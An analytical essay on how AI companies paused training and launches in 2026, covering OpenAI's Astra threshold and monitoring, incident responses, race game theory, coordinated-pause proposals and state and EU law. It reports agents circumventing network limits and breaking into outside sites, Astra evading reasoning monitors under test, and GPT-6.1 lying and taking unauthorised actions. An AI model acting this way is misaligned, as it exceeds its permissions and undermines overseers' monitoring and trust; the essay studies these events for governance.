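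For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It also makes pausing an ordinary duty for whoever is at work, without having to persuade the chief executive first.

Monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the models being monitored. If a training run uses half its computing to run the model and half to update it, monitoring raises the total by about 10%. Keeping up this monitoring may be a better test of OpenAI's safety culture than the two-week halt, because every run needs the extra computing, and a team short of time or chips will always have a reason to ask for less monitoring.

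### The evidence for launching Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, whether from criminals using the model or from the model itself.

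OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests where people or software tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch criminals whose requests Astra doesn't refuse.

To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added decoy targets, to see whether a model that could not solve a task would attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the protections it has in normal use, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

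In the safety overview it published at launch, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the launch, and it had become less reliable for this model. Reassuring results from other tests are also harder to trust when a model can hide its reasoning.

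Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. A spokesperson told Fortune that the launch had already been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first by the pause after the break-in and then by the extra time OpenAI took to make the launch safe. The threshold therefore caused only part of the delay, and OpenAI did not say how much.

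Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reported. She questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Her criticism is partly justified, because OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt itself and outsiders could not observe it. But OpenAI did more than publicity alone would have required, since it also held back its largest run, published the date when it restarted, and accepted a lasting computing burden.

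### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was at that level. In that respect it was stricter than the framework requires, and it avoided weeks of argument over whether the evidence was good enough.

OpenAI's framework stopped less work on Astra than its wording suggests. Some training and testing continued throughout because that work already met the new security requirements. OpenAI could reply that it had specified those requirements on the day it announced the finding, so the framework allowed any work that met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required.

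Outsiders cannot properly check either reading, because OpenAI was still working out the Critical standard while Astra was on hold. The framework still changed what OpenAI did. Without a Critical threshold, OpenAI might have treated a very good result on hacking tests as a selling point, and researchers would have had to argue from scratch that it was a reason to stop work.

The two-week halt to reinforcement learning had a different origin. The break-in exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research environments, whatever category its models belonged to.

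### OpenAI pauses again in September

The new monitoring soon detected a real incident. On 20 September, an agent in training could not reach a search engine, so it got around its network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported by 观察者网, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers took up the case three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work as planned, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand after two and a half hours.

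The alarm came well within OpenAI's 30-minute target. But if this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the teams should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the incident began, allowing 15 minutes for the alarm and 30 to rule out a mistake. The shutdown did not work, but OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the Hugging Face break-in and a useful guide to what to strengthen next.

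On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later, the company paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The pause also covered evaluations and any tool use by these models. 观察者网 says the incident of 20 September triggered the pause, while Condon links it to growing reports of agents going rogue.

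OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. That condition is much vaguer than the one that ends a freeze under Google's error budgets. OpenAI's confidence might depend on how badly it needed the model as well as on the safeguards. The company could, for example, have named the tests that the shutdown had to pass before training resumed.

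To pause after an incident, a company must also know that it happened. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June, but the company says it did not learn of this until August, so for about two months it could not have paused in response, however good its safety culture was. Australia's defence minister said his government did not hear about the intrusion until early September.

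### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after those disclosures, news broke that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model behaved dishonestly and took unauthorised actions in two evaluations, and did worse than its predecessor on both.

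Beaumont reported that the new model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful to customers, but also more likely to look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI was therefore giving up some of what it wanted to sell, which makes the cancellation more impressive than if the model had been poor.

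OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for deception or for ignoring instructions. But at the start of September the company had written that a model with Critical cyber capabilities needs protection against its own unauthorised actions. A version of Astra that kept to its limits less might have failed this requirement, and the threshold would then have played a part.

If GPT-6.1 missed a requirement that each new model behave at least as well as the last one, that requirement is useful because OpenAI can measure it and everyone knows the standard before training ends. It would be much less useful if the company tolerated small declines. If each version were allowed to fail 5% more often than the one before, the failure rate could be 63% higher after ten versions (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though nobody had accepted a large increase. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the best earlier model,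 would prevent this.

The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to cancel. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and the company had launched two smaller models the week before, so it had new products to offer. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump. Looking responsible helps a company at such a time, but that is no reason to think OpenAI invented the safety concerns.

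GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that it came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledged might hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 sometime in October, so to customers waiting for an upgrade, its cancellation must have looked much like a delay of two and a half to seven weeks.

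OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, on the day of the launch. It includes sections on internal use and on a form of deception. Whether OpenAI has solved the problem depends on how later models do on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed. The launch does not show when the September pause ended, because OpenAI may have finished much of the model's training before the pause began.

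### Anthropic's change of position

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI described its two-week halt, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

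Nolan doesn't say when the pause began. If it began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when Anthropic suggested that it didn't need to pause. If it began after 19 August, the company changed its mind quickly. Either way, outsiders who relied on the August statement would have misunderstood how Anthropic was responding.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to "motivated reasoning" by the model, which kept concluding that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These repairs are sensible, but limiting internet access during dangerous tests would have been an obvious precaution before July.

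Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needed more than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced several further measures, including a six-week pause in pretraining and separate restrictions on general launches and internal use. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his paragraph announcing the pause. News reports tended to conflate the measures. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

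Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to protect the model's files better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. This resembles a threshold in that the company set a standard, found that it fell short, and waited. But Anthropic chose the standard shortly before applying it, and Amodei's paragraph includes no measure of success. He wrote that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

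Waiting before pretraining has a practical advantage over waiting before a launch. The dangerous model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal it and it cannot escape from a test. There is also less pressure to go ahead, because there is no finished product and no customers are waiting for one. But Anthropic had to decide without test results showing what the model could do. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, it would lose almost half of it.

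The restriction on general launches is closer to an ordinary breach, because the people responsible know which safeguard is inadequate and what they have to fix. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes Amodei. It postponed some launches until it could improve the classifiers. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

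In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Anthropic's pause in the autumn of 2026, which no rule required, lends some support to this claim and to Holden Karnofsky's case against a binding promise to pause. But the public knows only about the decisions to stop, not about any in which Anthropic's leaders considered stopping and decided to continue.

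### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents that summer, and Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped from internal testing environments. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause at the start of September, Nolan counted it as only the second leading AI company to do so. This implies that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not announced a similar pause by then.

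Companies with fewer entries in the table may have repaired their systems without stopping, or stopped without telling anyone. The table includes only pauses that companies announced, and announcing a pause invites questions about what went wrong. OpenAI has the most entries, but this does not show that it had the weakest safeguards or the strongest safety culture.

### Threshold, incident or judgement

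Thresholds clearly prompted two of the thirteen decisions, about Claude Opus 4 and Astra, and contributed to a third, the hold on OpenAI's largest run. Three decisions were responses to incidents, one followed a government request, and six depended on the judgement of the company's leaders. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 might count as a threshold decision, and Anthropic's pretraining delay came after a summer of incidents, although Amodei did not name any of them as the cause.

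AI companies' pauses after incidents resemble Microsoft's halt in 2002 and Uber's in 2018. These pauses are weak evidence that the AI companies would stop because of a test result, before anyone had been harmed.

Leaders can decide earlier, and in several of these cases they did. The weakness of such decisions is that they depend on who is in charge and what else is happening that month. An engineer at Anthropic who wanted to stop a launch in 2027 could cite Amodei's decisions as precedent, but Amodei or a successor would be free to decide differently.

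Astra is therefore the most useful case. A threshold that OpenAI had published in advance led it to restrict work on its most important model before anyone had confirmed the danger, and this delayed the launch. But it is a single case that also involved an incident, and OpenAI built what it considered adequate safeguards within four weeks, which is much easier to wait for than a year.

OpenAI took five of the measures in the table between July and the end of September, and in September it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Its staff have presumably become better at stopping and restarting work. But the larger pauses were not routine. Each had its own scope and explanation, and senior leaders announced them as exceptional events. With a routine, someone could predict from a test result what would stop and what would allow it to resume.

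Some of the smaller measures come closer to this. The 30-minute rule applies to any serious alert, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a model to help improve later ones applies to every model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait begins without anyone having to discover a danger or challenge a superior, so nobody can be blamed for it. Anthropic calls the wait experimental and can drop it, and two weeks may be too short to matter, but it would still give staff regular practice at leaving a finished model unused.

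It is harder to see what happens to the people who call a stop. Beaumont attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 to concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained it publicly. That is a good sign, since a company that resented the objection would be less likely to let its safety team take credit for the decision.

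## Can one company wait if its rivals do not?

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and training in 2026, their rivals did not have to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when waiting is still in a company's interest.

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model that breaches a risk threshold, and each can launch now or wait for better safeguards. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion. If only one launches, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion. Each launch carries a chance of a disaster that costs the company responsible $50 billion, so a 2% chance reduces its expected profit by $1 billion. The table shows A's expected profit in billions of dollars. B's is the same with the roles reversed.

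| | 2% chance of disaster | 7% chance | 10% chance | 2% chance, but a disaster costs both companies $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A launches | 7 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Only B launches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both launch | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

At 2%, A does better by launching, whatever B does. It earns 7 instead of 5 if B waits, and 4 instead of 1 if B launches. B reasons the same way, so both launch and each earns 4, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

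At 10%, A does better by waiting whatever B does. Between 6% and 8%, A does best by copying B. At 7%, for example, if B waits, A earns 5 by waiting and 4.5 by launching. If B launches, A earns 1 by waiting and 1.5 by launching. A believable promise from B to wait would therefore be enough to make A wait at 7%. The same promise would not be enough at 2%, because A would earn more by launching even if B waited.

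A has no more reason to wait if a disaster at either company would hurt both, for instance by destroying the public's trust in AI. In the last column, A still gains $2 billion by launching if B waits and $3 billion if B launches, as in the first. A cannot prevent B's disaster by waiting, so that loss does not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about the race to build AI with general human-level abilities. The shared harm does make an agreement to wait more valuable, since moving from both launching to both waiting now gains each company $2 billion instead of $1 billion.

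The case for waiting alone would be even weaker if a catastrophe would ruin everyone. If each launch had a 50% chance of causing one and B launched, A's launch would raise the risk from 50% to 75%. The more dangerous A thinks B is, the less A can expect to reduce the risk by waiting.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In the table's example, if enmity toward B made A count being left behind as a loss of $3 billion instead of a gain of $1 billion, A would answer B's launch with its own until the chance of disaster reached 16%, not 8%.

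More surprisingly, the danger in their model also rises as teams learn more about each other, possibly because a team that knows a rival is close behind can see exactly how much it would gain by taking less care over safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) qualifies this picture by letting two firms adjust their speed anywhere between a complete pause and full speed, while safety work advances at a steady rate. Both firms may then keep to a slower pace, presumably because each expects the other to speed up if it does. Slowing down is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety work advances faster and the firms care more about the future. But even if safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, racing can remain stable, and under some conditions it is the only stable outcome.

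*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is consistent with the 2013 result. Without an agreement, knowing a rival's position may encourage a company to cut corners, but once there is an agreement, the same knowledge lets each company check that the other is keeping it.

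The fear of falling behind can sustain a race even when the risk is very high. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe one gets 121.6 if no disaster occurs, so mutual safety is stable only when the maximum risk is at least 51.5% (0.485 × 121.6 ≈ 59). If both develop unsafely, each gets 68 without a disaster, while a player who switches to safety alone gets only 5.4, so mutual unsafe development remains stable up to a maximum risk of about 92%. Between these two levels, each player does best by copying the other, and this range is much wider than in the table. The figures depend on the points the researchers chose and don't measure how risky real AI models are.

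### The case for and against waiting alone

A company that waits may lose customers, staff and political influence to less careful rivals. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and others adopt them to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He thinks the strategy works better for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He opposes a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

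Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but cannot convince others that it is high. A lone pause during this period might look like a false alarm and leave the company with less credibility later. He does not rule out that pausing alone could someday be the best way to warn others, but he opposes promising to do so in advance.

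A delay can change what rivals believe about the risk. If company A explains why it is waiting and convinces company B that the chance of disaster is 10% instead of 2%, B's best choice changes from launching to waiting. This depends on A publishing enough evidence for B to check. If A says only that it wants more time, B may conclude that A's model is behind schedule.

Another reply is that any company can use the argument to excuse any launch. If companies A and B each believe they are the more responsible developer, each can justify launching to keep the other from leading, and both may be sincere. The competitor clauses in several companies' safety policies formalise this reasoning. To make the argument testable, a company would have to state in advance how much of its lead it would give up to avoid a given risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the benefits of racing may be smaller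 than its supporters think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so launching to stay ahead of a reckless rival may lead other companies to take more risks.

The argument about rivals is also much weaker when the company itself would bear most of the harm, as in the table's 10% column.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning, though he does not name them.

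In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would take advantage of a pause, but both companies would still prefer a deal in which both wait. Suppose instead that company B trails company A and expects to earn $2 billion if both wait but $3 billion if both launch, because racing is its only chance to catch up. B then has no reason to accept a deal, and A cannot persuade it by waiting first. Someone would have to pay B, change its view of the risk or compel it to wait.

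Karnofsky is probably right about some companies, but a deal among the others could still be useful. Two leading companies could agree to wait for as long as their lead over a third allows. A rival's interest in a pause can also change. A company that has just had a serious incident may welcome a pause it would have rejected a month earlier.

### What rivals did in 2026

The delays of 2026 are a first test of these arguments. Anthropic's training pause became public two weeks after OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed it to its own incidents, so the timing is poor evidence that one company copied the other. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause could still be a guide for others.

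OpenAI does not seem to have lost much demand by launching Astra late. Eight days after the launch, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Some customers may have gone elsewhere during the delay, but the company still had more demand than it could serve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its later pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost". That post gives no figure, and OpenAI had an interest in stressing the cost because it was arguing for shared rules.

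Not all of Anthropic's rivals slowed down. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the day before Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve AI. Johnson interpreted Anthropic's delay as a nudge to other companies to support a larger halt. By early December it was too soon to tell whether the delay had won that support or would help Google get ahead.

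Companies more readily copied less burdensome steps. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had let some in, although a White House accord had also encouraged this. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on his company's training progress, Anthropic published its own within two weeks. The Race to the Top may therefore work for openness and testing, which demand relatively little of a company, but not for delays that make it lose its lead.

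### Agreeing to wait together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to arrange a slowdown, but did not ask for one to begin.

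OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and helped to write it. Its endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, placed the need for slower progress "at some point in the future". OpenAI's own pauses that summer suggest that the need arose quickly. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported. That month, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately, in a text on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

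Any such framework needs a trigger for pausing. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed using evaluation results, in a scheme they call coordinated pausing. Suppose companies A and B agree to test whether their models can design a new pathogen, and A's model can. Under a shared rule, A pauses and B also stops comparable work until the companies know which safeguards are adequate. A then has less reason to hide or reinterpret the result, because reporting it no longer lets B get ahead.

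The rule also gives B a strong reason to dispute A's test. If B is about to launch a model, it will question whether A's result applies to that model. A might also be tempted to call a pause when it is behind. An outside body could run the tests and decide when work may resume, but it would need access to both companies' most valuable secrets.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. In Constantin's summary, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where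 to set this limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower values are better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki had proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on this and other measurements.

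Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's measure of overall capability gave them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
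- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged the first problem. On the second, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

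Kaplan's third objection is the most serious, because obeying a limit could lead companies to make their models more dangerous. He suggests also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close some loopholes, but companies would have to agree on four measures instead of one, some of which are much harder to compare between companies.

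### A waiting period for new models

A limit based on time requires less of this measurement. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it in research on the next one. Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build a better one.

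A waiting period only partly interrupts research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is so short because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's estimate depends on an uncertain forecast, but their explanation for the short delay seems sound whatever the exact dates.

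Anthropic's researchers keep working during its 14-day wait, so a company with a three-month lead that waited alone in the same way would lose less than two weeks of that lead. If every company waited as long, their relative positions would change even less. They would still have to agree on which models count and when training ends, since a company that keeps updating a model could claim that it has never finished training it.

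### Would competition law allow it?

Competition law in the US and the EU forbids many agreements between rivals to restrict what they sell, because these can raise prices and deprive customers of better products. An agreement to hold back AI models could fall under these rules even if the companies' motive is safety. Suspicion of that motive would sometimes be reasonable, because two leading companies could use a shared safety limit to avoid an expensive contest, or set the limit where it mostly hinders a smaller rival.

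Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that each company could adopt individually, which looks less like an agreement between them. But if the companies discuss the limit before they all adopt it, a regulator might still infer one. Their legal position would be stronger if a government set or supervised the limit, and if they shared test results but not prices or launch plans. A narrow rule that ends once specified safeguards are in place would be easier to defend than a general promise to slow down.

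## What can laws and outside scrutiny add?

A government can require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, protect employees who report violations, or give an outside body the power to block a launch. So far lawmakers have relied mostly on frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

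The EU's AI Act places duties on companies with the most advanced models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety chapter, whose drafters assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
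|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
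| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the Act itself | The Code lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Can officials stop a launch on safety grounds? | No | No | They don't approve launches, but can order a recall |

### A legal duty to follow the framework

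The two state laws apply in full to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it launches a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must then follow what it has written.

The laws can require a company to delay a launch only if the company has promised to do so. Suppose its framework rules out a launch until its filters block 99% of dangerous requests in tests. If the filters block only 97% and the company launches anyway, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue.

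A company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards faces much less legal risk, and Stelling and colleagues found wording like this in most frameworks. The laws may make such wording more common, because precise promises now carry a legal risk that vague ones don't. A company can also change its promise. Both laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could apparently lower the 99% requirement, launch, and explain the change a few weeks later. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which nothing in the law required it to keep.

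It may also be unclear which of its promises a company is legally required to keep. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 the company published a separate document to meet its legal requirements. A court might have to decide whether the duty to comply covers both documents.

The state fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. The invented company that would lose $100 million by waiting could pay SB 53's maximum fine for one violation and still be $99 million better off. In New York, where the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, it would take 34 violations for the fines to reach $100 million. Late changes cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million, according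 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A European fine could change the calculation. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, so the company would expect to lose money by launching if it put the chance of the full fine above one in three. But a regulator would first have to show that the company had broken the AI Act.

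The New York law does prohibit launches in one situation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. Neither requirement depends on how safe the model is, so a company that met both could launch a dangerous one.

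Both laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is arguable whether either law would have required a report.

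### What the EU Code asks for

The Code comes closer to requiring a delay. A company that signs it agrees to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also include a safety margin in case tests are weak or people get around the safeguards.

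However, the company both writes the criteria for what is acceptable and decides whether the model meets them. It sends its report on the model to the EU's AI Office by launch, or up to 15 business days later if it sends a shorter version first. Officials may therefore not see the full justification until three weeks after customers start using the model. The company must explain in the report how it decided to proceed and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold, which at least makes a bad decision harder to disguise afterwards.

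The Code divides responsibility much as the three lines of defence model does. A company meets the requirement if, among other things, an executive who runs research or products is responsible for the risks, and another executive, with no responsibility for that business, monitors how the company manages them. Internal auditors or a similar group check the system, and a board committee or another independent body oversees it. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, but the Code does not give any of them a veto.

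Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk, and managers who act on internal reports. These examples are sensible but optional, and none concerns what happens to a launch, so a company could satisfy most of them without ever having delayed one.

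According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A recall is of little use once people have downloaded a model.

### Protecting people who report a breach

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also prohibits contracts that prevent such reports, which would have mattered to OpenAI's staff before 2024. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with an executive it accuses of wrongdoing.

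An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Shifting the burden of proof is useful because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. A court can also order temporary relief, and an appeal does not suspend it.

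These protections are stronger because the company has a duty to comply with the framework. An engineer who sees that the filters block 97% of requests instead of the promised 99% can report a violation without proving that a catastrophe is likely. If the framework is vague, though, she has to argue about the danger itself, and the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

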